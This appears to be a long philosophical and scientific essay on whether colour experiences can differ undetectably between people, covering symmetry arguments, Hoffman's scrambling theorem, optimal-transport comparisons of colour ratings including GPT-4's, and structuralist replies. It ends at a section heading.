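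An automorphism of a structure is a rearrangement that preserves all its relations. If *b* and *b*′ are two bridges that fit, then *b*′ ∘ *b*⁻¹ is an automorphism of the colours. It takes each colour back to its tile state under *b*, then to the colour that *b*′ assigns to that state. Conversely, *b* followed by any automorphism of the colours is also a bridge that fits. The number of fitting bridges therefore equals the number of automorphisms, including the one that leaves every colour unchanged.

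This count assumes that Cai's colours are drawn from the same set as the observer's. The colour example in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* similarly assumes that a large class of humans have the same set of possible colour experiences as one "standard observer". The paper writes Aut(*E*) for the group of automorphisms of a space of experiences *E*.

Palmer starts with Newton's colour circle. Any rotation about the centre, or reflection across a line through it, preserves the distances between colours, so the circle has infinitely many automorphisms. One reflection, whose axis passes through 550 nanometres, roughly the middle of the visible spectrum, reverses the order of the colours in the rainbow. A person with this inversion experiences purple where others experience red, and cyan where others experience yellow, but would still give all the usual similarity judgments.

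Asking which colours look like mixtures would expose the rainbow-reversed person. Red, yellow, green and blue each have a pure shade with no trace of another hue, and all other hues look like mixtures. The reversed person would see pure shades in things everybody calls orange, purple, cyan and yellow-green. Only eight automorphisms of the hue circle take pure hues to pure hues, and they are the symmetries of a square with the pure hues at its corners. One of them changes nothing, which leaves seven possible swaps.

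Colours also differ in saturation, or vividness, and in lightness. The most saturated yellow is much lighter than the most saturated blue, so a person who had the two swapped would judge a blueberry lighter than a lemon, unless black and white were swapped as well. By Palmer's count, three swaps survive, at least approximately:

- red with green;
- blue with yellow and black with white;
- all three pairs at once.

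Together with the normal assignment, that makes four bridges for an ordinary human being.

### What behaviour can settle

Palmer generalises from these cases to what he calls the isomorphism constraint, the conjecture that behaviour can specify another person's experiences only up to isomorphism. Two structures are isomorphic if their elements can be paired off so that all the relations match. So we can learn that another person's red is closer to their orange than to their green, but not what any of the three is like.

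He compares this to mathematics. The axioms of geometry state how points, lines and planes are related, and any objects that satisfy the axioms can serve as the points, lines and planes. In three-dimensional projective geometry, even swapping points and planes throughout leaves every theorem true.

The constraint is weaker than the number of automorphisms suggests, because an isomorphism can also map your colour experiences to a quite different set that you have never had. Palmer considers someone who processes information about wavelengths but experiences no colour at all. He also considers a person whose colour space is a shrunken version of yours, so that everything looks less vivid, but who is more sensitive to small differences in experience and so could tell exactly as many shades apart as you can.

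Even a perfectly asymmetric colour space would show only that nobody has your experiences in a different arrangement, not that anybody else has your experiences. The second conclusion also requires the assumption that people share a set of experiences, which Palmer thinks is hard to justify given how much people's visual systems differ.

### Brown, pink and the extra shades

Palmer's three swaps rely on symmetries that are only approximate. The philosopher C. L. Hardin argued that human colour space is too irregular for an inversion to go undetected.

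People can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. The Munsell system, a standard arrangement of colours, reflects this by spacing five hues equally around a circle: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Purple lies between blue and red, so the stretch from blue to red is twice as long as the stretch from yellow to green. Suppose the longer stretch contains 20 distinguishable hues and the shorter one contains 10. Someone who experienced bluish reds as yellowish greens would have only 10 experiences for 20 hues, and would confuse hues that other people can tell apart.

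Darkening and paling also affect hues unequally. Dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. Pale red is pink, while pale green still looks green. English has basic words for brown and pink, and for the mixtures orange and purple, but none for blue-green or yellow-green. Palmer considers whether such words reflect natural divisions in experience, since the same small set of basic colour categories appears across languages.

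If so, we can work out which swaps each irregularity would expose. For example, the red-green swap turns orange into yellow-green, so a person with that swap should wonder why English has a separate word for a colour that looks yellow-green to them. Colour names wouldn't expose the swap of blue with yellow and black with white, because it exchanges orange with purple and both have names.

| Irregularity | Red-green | Blue-yellow and black-white | All three |
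|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hues between blue and red | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| Dark yellow is a distinct colour, brown | hidden | exposed | exposed |
| Pale red is a distinct colour, pink | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| Orange and purple stand out among the mixtures | exposed | hidden | exposed |

The last three rows are weaker evidence than the first. Palmer doubts that the differences they describe would be easy to detect, because somebody who had used the English colour words since childhood might no longer find them strange. The first row concerns which hues a person can distinguish, and no training in vocabulary would supply the missing ones. (Greater sensitivity might, as in Palmer's example of the shrunken colour space.)

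Justin Broackes, another philosopher, goes further. According to Ross's *Spectrum Inversion*, he holds that saturated red and green differ enough in lightness that swapping them would also require swapping black and white, which would always be detectable. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* likewise finds enough asymmetries to rule out every systematic inversion. It adds that the extra hues between blue and red may follow from yellow's weaker colour content, and so may not be a separate asymmetry.

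This evidence makes a hidden swap among ordinary people unlikely, provided they share a stock of experiences and correctly describe the similarities between those experiences. It does not make smaller differences less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1968 experiment in which Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people to find the green that was neither bluish nor yellowish. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, although light 15 nanometres from a person's pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. The same light therefore seems to give different people different experiences, but unlike a hidden swap, this difference shows in their choices.

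### Swapped pigments and a drug

Palmer thinks that people with red and green swapped may exist. The visual system computes red and green from the difference between the signals of the eye's long-wavelength and medium-wavelength cones. In one kind of red-green colour blindness, the long-wavelength cones contain the medium-wavelength pigment. In another, the medium-wavelength cones contain the long-wavelength pigment. A person who inherited both conditions would have the two pigments exchanged and could still tell red from green. Nobody has found such a person, and Palmer infers that if they exist, the swap must be very hard or impossible to detect from behaviour.

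Ross accepts that it is biologically plausible for people to have exchanged pigments, but denies that biology shows their experiences would be exchanged too. That conclusion requires phenomenal internalism, the view that what an experience is like depends only on what is inside the perceiver. Externalists hold that the tomato's surface also helps to make the experience one of red. On their view, people with exchanged pigments might still see tomatoes as red, by a different physical route. The two views amount to different universal bridges, and finding somebody with exchanged pigments wouldn't decide between them.

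Palmer imagines a better experiment, in which one person takes a drug, "invertacillin", that quickly exchanges the two pigments and leaves memory and the use of colour words intact. The person would presumably report that blood now looked green and grass red. The experimenter still wouldn't know what blood had looked like to that person before or after, only that the red-green dimension had flipped. But if a biological difference between two people exactly matched the drug's effect, and no other difference between them mattered, one of them could take the drug to find out how the world looks to the other. Palmer thinks the chances of carrying this out are vanishingly small, because it requires a complete list of the biological factors that affect colour experience.

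Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block, two philosophers who defend the possibility of inversion, use a change within one person to argue for an undetectable difference between two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in four steps:

1. A person's colours could swap overnight, and the person would notice.
2. The person could then learn to call tomatoes "red" again while still remembering how they used to look.
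3. The person could lose that memory and afterwards behave just as if there had been amnesia but no swap.
4. If so, someone could have had swapped colours from birth.

The asymmetries of colour space are a problem for the third step, since the swapped person would still confuse some hues. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others have also asked why we should be sure that the adaptation doesn't reverse the swap in experience. If nothing seems wrong to the person after the amnesia, their experiences may have returned to normal.

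The fourth step assumes that we can compare experiences between people. On what Shoemaker calls the Frege-Schlick view, comparisons make sense within one person's life but not between two people. "My tomatoes look different today" can then be true, while "tomatoes look different to you than to me" is neither true nor false. On this view, the choice between bridges for another person is indeterminate, even though each person can detect a change in their own experience.

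### Carrying the relations along

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argued in *The scrambling theorem* (2006) that the shape of colour space does not affect whether inversion is logically possible. The theorem covers every one-to-one rearrangement of colours, including one that swaps orange with green and leaves the rest unchanged. The 11 basic colours of English could be arranged in 11! = 39,916,800 ways.

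The proof extends the algebra of Cai's tones. Let *b* assign to each object the colour experience that Ana has when she looks at it. Let *J* be the function that takes three of her experiences and returns her answer to the question "Is the first more like the second than like the third?" Now choose any rearrangement π of the colours, and let Ben experience π(*b*(*s*)) when he looks at object *s*. To make up for this, give Ben a different answering function:

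*J*′(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *J*(π⁻¹(*x*), π⁻¹(*y*), π⁻¹(*z*)).

It undoes the rearrangement and then answers as Ana would. For any three objects *r*, *s* and *t*,

*J*′(π(*b*(*r*)), π(*b*(*s*)), π(*b*(*t*))) = *J*(*b*(*r*), *b*(*s*), *b*(*t*)),

so Ben always gives Ana's answer. The same method works for naming, sorting and anything else that leads from experiences to behaviour. If a mental operation *F* leads from one experience to another, Ben's version is π ∘ *F* ∘ π⁻¹. At no point does π have to preserve distances, so the asymmetries can't block the construction.

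Hoffman concludes that conscious experiences are not identical with functional relations, because the relations can stay the same while the experiences change. If that is right, it refutes functionalism about colour experience, the view that having a certain experience just is being in a state with a certain functional role.

### Whether the carried relation is still similarity

Alex Byrne and David Hilbert, philosophers who work on colour, replied to Hoffman in a paper whose title puts "proof" in quotation marks. The step from *J* to *J*′ most needs testing.

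Let π swap orange and green. Ana and Ben look at a tomato, a carrot and a lime. Ana experiences red, orange and green, while Ben experiences red, green and orange. Both say that the tomato's colour is more like the carrot's than the lime's. This is true of Ana's experiences, but applied to Ben's it means that red is more like green than like orange.

If being more like orange than like green is part of what it is to be red, then Ben is wrong about his own experiences, and *J*′ detects some relation other than similarity that produces the same words. If similarity for Ben is instead whatever *J*′ detects, then his experience of the tomato really is closer to his experience of the carrot, but it is no longer clear why we should call the first experience red and the second green.

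An example from arithmetic shows why the algebra alone can't settle this. If we swap 3 and 4 everywhere and adjust "comes before", addition and all the other relations to match, every truth of arithmetic has a true counterpart in the new system. It doesn't follow that 4 could have come before 3, because the swap only renames the numbers, and the adjusted relation is not the relation of coming before.

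Hoffman's defenders could accept that Ben is wrong about his own experiences. People make mistakes about their inner lives, and a lifelong, systematic mistake involves no obvious contradiction. The possibility of such a mistake would show that behaviour can't logically guarantee even the relations among experiences, so Palmer's constraint would depend on people reporting those relations correctly. But it wouldn't refute a functionalist who counts real similarity among the relations that define an experience, because by that standard Ana and Ben differ functionally. The refutation works only if *J* and *J*′ count as the same relation.

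A more basic objection is that the proof assumes a set of experiences that remain the same when their roles change. A functionalist who thinks that an experience is nothing more than its role denies that such experiences exist. On that view, if green takes over the whole role of orange, it *is* orange, and π has only changed the names.

How many bridges are left for three colours depends on how much of an experience's nature lies in its relations.

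| What makes an experience the one it is | Equal distances | Isosceles pattern | Three different distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its relations | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Its similarities, and something more | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Its relations alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is Hoffman's, and the second gives the count by automorphisms. In the third row, every swap that preserves the relations is a relabelling, so only one bridge remains even when all the distances are equal.

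Philosophers have defended the position in each row. Shoemaker is close to the second. He explains the similarities between experiences functionally but identifies the individual colour feelings with states of the nervous system. Austen Clark is nearer the third, and thinks that explaining the similarities also explains the feelings. Ross reports the standard complaint against Clark, that relations among internal states may account for how red compares with orange but not for red or orange themselves. Timothy Schoettle argues that similarity and difference are fundamental in how we represent coloured objects, with no redness or greenness apart from the particular things we call red and green.

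The second row has the most in its favour. A red closer to green than to orange is hard to make sense of, which counts against the first row. Anyone who accepts the third row has to explain away the apparent possibility of swapping two colours in a perfectly symmetrical set. The inverted spectrum seems plausible because such a swap seems possible, though this may be an illusion.

### The same instruction, opposite results

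Group theory, the mathematics of symmetries, lets us apply the same test to mental operations. We can describe each colour by the amounts of red, green and blue in it, and we can arrange these three channels in six ways. In one thought experiment, Ana has a twin who is functionally just like her, but the red and blue channels of the twin's experience are exchanged.

Some operations work the same way in both twins. Either twin can imagine a scene in grey, because removing the colour before exchanging the channels gives the same result as removing it afterwards. Mathematicians call such operations equivariant.

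Both twins are now asked to shift every colour one step around a cycle, from red to green, green to blue and blue to red. Ana looks at a tomato, experiences red and imagines green. Her twin looks at the same tomato and experiences blue, but also imagines green, because the twin must behave as Ana does and green is the same for both. Ana's rule takes blue to red, so in going from blue to green the twin has moved one step around the cycle in the opposite direction.

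In symbols, if *c* is the cycle and *s* the exchange of red and blue, the twin performs *s* ∘ *c* ∘ *s*⁻¹, which equals *c*⁻¹. This is the formula for Ben's mental operations, with *s* in place of π. The twins share an operation in the full sense only if it is equivariant. For any other operation, functional sameness means that the twin performs a counterpart of Ana's operation.

This isn't a contradiction, so inversion remains possible. But it is less straightforward than it first appeared, because if colour words name experiences, the twins can't both follow the instruction to turn red into green, green into blue and blue into red. If the words instead name whatever tomatoes, grass and the sky produce in each twin, both follow it correctly. The issue is what the colour words refer to, as it was for the observer who called Cai's experience "cyan".

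### What kind of possibility the theorem shows

Even if Hoffman's proof works, it shows only that an inversion is logically possible, meaning that it involves no contradiction. To be metaphysically possible, it must also be consistent with the nature of things. For example, "gold has some other atomic number" is not a contradiction in terms, because we can learn only by investigation that the number is 79. But most philosophers hold that gold couldn't have had a different one. If seeing red is a certain functional or neural state, an inversion that keeps the state but changes the experience could be impossible in the same way.

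Nomological possibility is narrower still, since it excludes anything that would break a law of nature. *A dualist theory of experience* describes the philosopher David Chalmers's principle that beings with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences in every world with our laws. The principle rules out functional duplicates with inverted colours in our world but leaves them metaphysically possible. Hoffman's theorem is compatible with this principle and explicitly leaves open the possibility that functional relations cause experiences.

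*An affirmative answer to John Locke's question of colour scrambling* makes the stronger claim that scrambling is possible without violating scientific laws. The significance of this claim depends on which laws it covers. Present physics has no laws about experiences, so it is compatible with any assignment of colour experiences to brain states, including one in which nobody experiences colour. If there are also laws connecting brains with experiences, whether scrambling breaks them depends on what they are, which we can't discover through algebra.

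Attempts to rule out inverted colours have also faced problems. Clayton Littlejohn, in *On the Coherence of Inversion*, examines an argument about twin sisters, Ingrid and Norma, who supposedly have inverted colours but learned English from the same parents. Shown a red tile, both sincerely say it is red, so both believe it. If they are then told that the lighting was odd, both say that the tile *seemed* red. Since both know their own minds, the argument goes, the tile did seem red to both, so there was no inversion.

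Littlejohn applies the same argument to another pair of sisters. Amy can tell red from green and Belinda can't, but their parents make sure that neither ever sees anything red. Both learn to call green things "green", and both know that a green tile seemed green to them. The argument would imply that the tile seemed the same to both, and that colour blindness is a myth. So it must go wrong somewhere, and Littlejohn thinks it infers shared experiences too quickly from shared words and beliefs. He concludes that even someone attracted to functionalism can reasonably stay undecided about whether inversion is possible.

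### Minds with symmetrical colours

The irregularities of human colour vision are accidents of our biology, and other minds may lack them. Block imagines people much like us who find a word for light green as natural as a word for pink. Shoemaker's example is someone who sees only black, white and shades of grey. Reversing this scale swaps black with white and keeps neighbouring shades next to each other. If the steps are even, the scale has two automorphisms, so two bridges fit. Jeff Speaks (2007) notes in *Intentionalist reply 1* that a creature with some other symmetrical sense would raise the same problems, whether or not we called its experiences colours.

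Broackes denies that black and white could be reversed without detection. Kalderon and Hilbert (2000) argue in *Color and the Inverted Spectrum* that every possible version of the inverted spectrum argument is unsound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that any possible space of sensory qualities must be asymmetrical. They explain what a colour experience is like by what it represents, and what it represents by its conceptual role. This gives them good reason to want asymmetry, because two experiences in mirror-image positions would have the same relations to all the others and could be distinguished only by their external causes.

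But wanting asymmetry doesn't show that every mind must have it. Cai's three colours, each equally different from the other two, seem coherent, and nothing in the description of the cellular automaton rules them out. One possible mind of this kind is enough to refute the claim that similarity relations always fix the bridge, even if they fix it for every human. To defend that claim, one has to show either that such a mind is impossible or that swapping its colours would change nothing. Hardin's evidence can't show either, because it concerns human eyes and brains.

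## Matching people's colour judgements without labels

Hardin's irregularities count against particular swaps, but they don't measure how irregular human colour space is as a whole. Measuring this requires similarity ratings for many colours, and a way to compare two people's ratings without first assuming that one person's red corresponds to the other's. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) attempted this with 93 colours. The work came from Masafumi Oizumi's laboratory in Tokyo and Naotsugu Tsuchiya's in Melbourne.

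### From ratings to distances

The team recruited native English speakers online, 488 from the general population (whom the paper calls colour-neurotypical) and 548 who described themselves as colour-blind. The team excluded people who failed attention checks or whose answers changed too much when they rated the same pairs a second time. The colour-blind group also took a version of the Ishihara test, in which people with typical vision can read numbers hidden among coloured dots. The team excluded those who read the numbers too well to be colour-blind, and those who missed even numbers that colour-blind people can read, which suggested they were pretending. This left 426 neurotypical and 257 colour-blind participants. Most of the colour-blind participants probably had some form of red-green colour blindness.

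In each trial, two coloured discs appeared on a grey background for a quarter of a second, and the participant rated how different they looked, from 0 to 7. The colour-blind participants saw a slightly different layout and used a scale from −4 to 4 without a zero, which also has eight steps. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. Each neurotypical participant rated 162 of these pairs, and each colour-blind participant rated 81.

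Since nobody came close to rating every pair, the team pooled the answers. It drew 128 people at random, took 75 ratings from each and treated the 9,600 ratings as if they came from one observer. It then placed the 93 colours as points in a space so that the distances between them matched the ratings as closely as possible. These distances form a 93-by-93 table, the group's dissimilarity matrix.

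### Finding the match

Researchers usually compare two such matrices by lining them up colour by colour and measuring how strongly the entries correlate. This assumes that a red patch gives both groups corresponding experiences. It can show that the groups judge the patches differently, but it does not test whether red relates to the other colours for one group as blue does for the other.

Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport leaves out the labels. Imagine that each of Ana's colours holds an equal pile of sand, and that we have to move all the sand onto Ben's colours so that each of his ends up with an equal pile. A transport plan Γ records how much goes where, with Γ*ᵢₖ* as the amount that moves from Ana's colour *i* to Ben's colour *k*. If there are *n* colours and one unit of sand, every row and every column of Γ adds up to 1/*n*. Write *D* for Ana's distances and *D*′ for Ben's. The best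 plan is the one with the lowest cost, where

cost = Σ (*Dᵢⱼ* − *D*′*ₖₗ*)² Γ*ᵢₖ* Γ*ⱼₗ*, summed over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*.

Suppose sand moves from Ana's colour *i* to Ben's *k*, and from Ana's *j* to Ben's *l*. If *k* and *l* are as far apart for Ben as *i* and *j* are for Ana, the bracket is zero and these moves add nothing to the total. Otherwise they add an amount that grows with the square of the discrepancy and with the amounts of sand moved. The formula contains no distance between a colour of Ana's and a colour of Ben's, so the plan depends only on the distances within each set.

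For example, Ana and Ben each rate how far apart three colour patches look. Ana rates red and purple 1 apart, purple and blue 2 apart, and red and blue 2.5 apart. Ben rates the same pairs 2, 1 and 2.5 apart. In a one-to-one match, the weight between each patch and its match is 1/3 and each pair of colours is counted twice, so the total mismatch is 2/9 of the sum of the three squared differences.

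| Ana's red, purple, blue go to Ben's | Squared discrepancies | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| red, purple, blue | 1 + 1 + 0 | 0.44 |
| blue, purple, red | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| purple, red, blue | 1 + 0.25 + 2.25 | 0.78 |
| red, blue, purple | 2.25 + 1 + 0.25 | 0.78 |
| purple, blue, red | 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.11 |
| blue, red, purple | 2.25 + 0 + 2.25 | 1 |

The best match pairs Ana's red with Ben's blue. We would expect this if Ben had red and blue experiences exchanged and rated his experiences honestly. A labelled comparison would give a correlation of about 0.14 between their distances, and a reader could not tell from that figure that exchanging red and blue removes the whole disagreement.

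For 93 colours, the number of one-to-one matches has 145 digits, and a plan can also match one colour partly to several others. No computer can try them all. The search starts from a random plan and improves it in small steps, so it can get stuck in a plan that no small change improves. The team ran the search 200 times for each comparison, varying the strength of an extra term that favours spread-out plans, and kept the plan with the smallest mismatch between the two groups' judgements. The team used the labels only afterwards, to count how often a colour's strongest match was the same colour in the other group.

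### Three kinds of comparison

Kawakita and colleagues repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups. The table shows the average percentage of colours for which the same colour in the other group ranked first, in the top three or in the top five.

| Groups | First | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotypical and neurotypical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
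| Neurotypical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The match between colour-blind and neurotypical groups failed even though their labelled distances correlate fairly well, at 0.66 in the pair that the paper describes in detail. The correlation is 0.88 for two neurotypical groups and 0.91 for two colour-blind ones. The team thinks the match failed because of a local difference, with reddish and greenish colours close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart for the neurotypical ones. In the team's simulations, pairs of structures that all correlated at about 0.7 gave results ranging from near-perfect matches to chance.

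A failed match is therefore hard to interpret colour by colour, so the 3.8% doesn't mean that 96% of colours look different to colour-blind people. Blues might look the same to them as to everyone else, and the search would still miss the correspondence if differences around red and green made another plan fit better overall.

### Pooled groups and single people

Two random samples from one population should resemble each other, and the team describes the comparisons within each population partly as a check that the method works. These comparisons show little about how much individuals differ. Suppose four people in five rate the three patches as Ana does and the fifth rates them as Ben does. Every large random group will then have average distances of about 1.2, 1.8 and 2.5, so any two such groups will match red with red, even though a fifth of the people in them have red and blue exchanged.

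The team estimates that matching individuals would require more than 4,000 ratings from each person, nearly the full set of pairs, and it plans to collect such data. In announcing the study, the University of Tokyo (2025) called the question of whether we see colours the same way "impossible to answer at present".

Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, had participants compare 58 colours, three at a time, and built a separate three-dimensional colour space for each person. Each person's space predicted their remaining answers better than other people's spaces did, so the differences between people were reliable. The spaces also fell into two clusters, which a map pooled across participants would blend. Colours formed more distinct categories in one cluster and shaded into each other more continuously in the other.

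These individual comparisons kept the labels, since they used one person's space to predict another person's answers about the same patches. They show that people differ in how similar they find two colours, but they did not test whether one person's red matches another person's blue. Tsuchiya has said that some participants' colour experience is intermediate between that of the typical and atypical groups, according to Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026), a summary of a *New Scientist* feature. If so, the sharp contrast between the pooled groups may hide a gradual transition.

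### Which rival bridges the match excludes

Each row and column of a dissimilarity matrix stands for a colour patch, and the experiences that the patches produce affect the matrix only through the ratings. If Ben's colour experiences are swapped relative to Ana's but he gives exactly the same ratings, their matrices are identical, and matching her red patch with his red patch produces no mismatch.

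So the experiment is relevant to bridges only if we assume that people rate patches by how similar the resulting experiences are, and that everyone's experiences are drawn from the same set. Under these assumptions, the table shows what different bridges for a second group would imply for a comparison with a neurotypical group.

| Bridge for the second group | Expected match | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|
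| Colours rearranged so that their similarities change | Red with some other colour | Yes |
| Colours rearranged so that their similarities stay the same | Several matches fit equally well | Largely |
| Colour-blind people have everyone else's experiences of every patch | Red with red | Yes |
| Different colours for a minority of the group | Red with red | No |

The second row is evidence against automorphisms such as exchanging red with green. If that exchange preserved all the distances, the exchanged plan would fit the distances exactly as well as the correct one, and the choice between them in each of the 20 comparisons would depend on random noise. The average of 94% for the first five makes that unlikely. The result supports Hardin's view that human colour space is lopsided, and unlike his examples it doesn't depend on words such as "brown" or "pink". But the choice of patches may contribute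 to the asymmetry, because a set with more reds than greens would be lopsided even if the colour space were not.

Without the two assumptions, many more bridges remain possible. A scrambled person with a compensating way of judging similarity, as in Hoffman's theorem, would match red with red. So would someone whose experiences have the usual relations but are unlike any Ana has had, or someone with no experiences at all. Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences.

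There are also reasons to doubt the first assumption. The team warns that ratings may reflect participants' concepts as well as how the colours look. The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni told *New Scientist*, as Infobae reports, that the ratings might measure memory more than experience. Her group therefore masked some colours so that participants were not fully aware of seeing them. Ratings of the consciously seen colours formed a coherent structure, while ratings of the masked colours were chaotic. This suggests that, at least in people, an orderly map of colours depends on conscious perception.

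Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes how Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels used brain scans to record activity in the visual areas of 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows. From patterns found across people, they could predict which colour a particular person was looking at. Bartels says that this doesn't answer how it feels to see red. It does indicate that both the physical states that go with a colour and their roles are alike in different people. A bridge that assigns red to a role and one that assigns it to a physical state may then agree about nearly every human, which makes it hard to choose between them by studying humans.

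### A language model with human colour ratings

The same team had already applied the method to language models. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) compared the human ratings with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models received the colours only as hex codes, six-character codes that specify how much red, green and blue a screen should mix, and rated how different the colours in each pair were on the scale from 0 to 7. The team averaged five full sets of ratings from each model.

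GPT-4 matched the neurotypical participants on 91.4% of the colours, while GPT-3.5 matched them on 11.8%. Two standard formulas for the distance between colours did much worse than GPT-4. LAB, the better known of the two for modelling perception, correlated with the human ratings at 0.71, close to GPT-4's 0.77, but matched on only 4.3% of the colours. GPT-4 was therefore not just applying one of these formulas to the codes. A version of GPT-4 given images of the patches did slightly worse than the text version.

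(The 91.4% is not comparable with the 51% for two human groups. For the comparison with the models, the team pooled all 426 neurotypical participants, which gives a less noisy map than a group of 128.)

These are early results, and later models have replaced both of these, but one good match is enough to raise the problem. In the same analysis, colour-blind people matched the neurotypical participants on 7.5% of the colours. If matching structure alone measured shared experience, GPT-4 would share far more of a typical person's colour experience than a colour-blind person does. Kawakita and colleagues mention the language models for this reason, and do not claim that the models are conscious.

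GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of text by people who see colours, and the prompt asked about colours that "people described". A system trained to continue such text might well reproduce human ratings whether or not it experienced anything, so the match is very weak evidence that it did. Language doesn't capture every kind of perception this well. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same method to compare people's visual judgments of materials with their verbal descriptions, and found that the two agreed about broad categories but not item by item. GPT-4's ratings are therefore impressive, but they show only that it could predict human judgments.

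People could also have learned their ratings from language, since the participants all spoke English. But Infobae reports that colour structures are similar across cultures and ages despite differences in colour vocabulary, so language is less likely to explain the whole pattern. The stronger reason to treat people differently from a language model is that they have similar eyes and brains. Inferring a shared experience from a match relies on that similarity, so the inference has much less support for a system built differently. Melloni's masking result doesn't provide the missing support, because a link between orderly ratings and consciousness in people need not hold for a language model.

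### Allen's criticism

*New Scientist* described the 2025 study as the strongest evidence yet that people share the same subjective experiences of colour. The philosopher Keith Allen disagrees in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. He takes the hypothesis behind the research to be that two people's experiences are identical if they have the same overall structure, and different if they don't. He points out that language models can produce matching structures, and that this doesn't show they experience colour. He adds that we can perhaps imagine people who do the same without experiencing colour, like the zombies philosophers describe, who behave as we do but have no inner life.

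In his main argument, Allen supposes that red looks different to you and to me, while all other colours look the same. The relations between red and the other colours would then differ, and so would our structures. If our structures are in fact the same, any difference in how we see red must come with differences in how we see other colours. Allen concludes that we could see every colour differently and still have the same structure.

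"Every" is too strong if we all draw on the same set of experiences. In Palmer's version of the red-green swap, for example, pure yellow and pure blue stay where they are. Kawakita and colleagues also don't assert the half of the hypothesis that Allen attacks, since they deny that matching structures are sufficient for having the same experiences. They do conjecture the other half, that people whose structures don't match have different experiences. But Allen's argument works against the magazine's interpretation, and against anyone who infers directly from the matching rates that my red is your red.

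### Newman's objection

In 1928 the British mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty for relying on structure alone. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Newman answered that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing, because any collection of things has any structure you like, provided there are enough of them.

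For example, we can define a relation called "gap" among a coin, a key and a button by choosing 1 for coin and key, 2 for key and button, and 2.5 for coin and button. The three objects then have the same structure as Ana's red, purple and blue. We could do this with any three objects, so the statement "some relation among these things has this structure" implies only that there are at least three of them.

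The objection does not apply to the experiment. The team chose the relation in advance, using people's ratings of how different two patches look, and such ratings can fail to match, as they did between neurotypical and colour-blind groups. The objection does apply to the claim that experiencing red simply *is* occupying a certain position in a structure. If any relation counts, the coin occupies that position too. Counting only felt similarity takes experience for granted in the definition, and an observer would need to know that Ben's ratings express felt similarity before she could apply the definition to him.

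The philosopher Lyre proposes a solution in a programme he calls neurophenomenal structuralism. On this view, particular experiences are strictly relational, and the relations that matter are physical ones in the brain. The brain forms maps whose structure is determined by relations in space and time, and that structure carries over to experience. This rules out "Gap", because it is defined only on paper and is not a physical relation in the brain.

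Counting only relations in space and time excludes fewer things than one might hope. If the coin, the key and the button lie on a table with distances of 1, 2 and 2.5 centimetres between them, those real spatial relations have the same structure as Ana's three colours. A structuralist can reply that the relations in a neural map affect what a person notices, remembers and says, while the distances between these objects have no comparable effects. That seems right, but it makes the theory depend on causes and effects as well as on structure. The theory must then specify which causes and effects matter, which is what people with rival bridges disagree about.

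### Whether relations fix an experience

Structuralists can still reply to Allen that if an experience consists entirely of its relations to all other experiences, his wholesale difference is only a relabelling. On this view, a complete match would be enough to make the experiences the same, and the experiment falls short only because 93 colours are a small part of a person's experience. Colours are also related to sounds, memories and moods, and Kawakita and colleagues expect that more relations will characterise an experience more uniquely. GPT-4's match would likewise cover only part of the structure, even if its ratings reflected the right kind of relation.

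The Finnish philosopher Kristjan Loorits defends a strong version of structural realism. Closer To Truth's *Loorits's Structural Realism* summarises his view that experiences are complex patterns of neural activity, built from vast networks of unconscious associations, which the brain misrepresents as simple qualities. This would explain why red seems to have a nature of its own, but only if its apparent simplicity really is a mistake. According to Infobae, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch maintains that some qualities of experience cannot be explained by any relational account.

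Tsuchiya and colleagues appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem from category theory, which describes mathematical objects through the arrows between them. The lemma implies that two objects are isomorphic if the arrows to them from every object match in a way that respects how arrows combine. Nothing expressible in arrows can then distinguish the two objects. They treat experiences as the objects and relations such as similarity as the arrows, and argue that characterising an experience's relations to all the others is enough to characterise the experience.

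In the version for distances, two colours *X* and *Y* that are equally far from every colour are the same colour, provided that different colours are always some distance apart. Let *d*(*Z*, *X*) be the distance between colours *Z* and *X*, and suppose that *d*(*Z*, *X*) = *d*(*Z*, *Y*) for every *Z*. When *Z* is *X*, the left side is zero, so *d*(*X*, *Y*) is also zero, and *X* and *Y* are the same colour.

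The theorem is sound, but it describes experience only if the arrows capture everything about an experience, which Mørch denies. Symmetry also limits what an observer can learn from distances alone. When cyan and magenta are equally far from yellow, the observer can't tell which is which, even though the proof distinguishes them because only cyan is at distance 0 from cyan.

The proof also requires measuring *X* and *Y* against the same *Z*, which is possible only within one person's experience. To use it for two people, we would have to say that Ana's red and Ben's red are equally far from the same orange. But each person's red is some distance from their own orange, and whether those two oranges are the same experience is part of what we wanted to find out.

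## One circuit that carries out several computations

The structuralist's best answer to the example of the coin, the key and the button was that distances on a table do not have the effects that a neural map has. Computationalism relies on such effects, because a physical computation is a pattern of states that cause other states. A computational bridge infers a system's experience from its computations, so it gives a single answer for each system only if there is a fact about which computation the system carries out.

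### AND or OR

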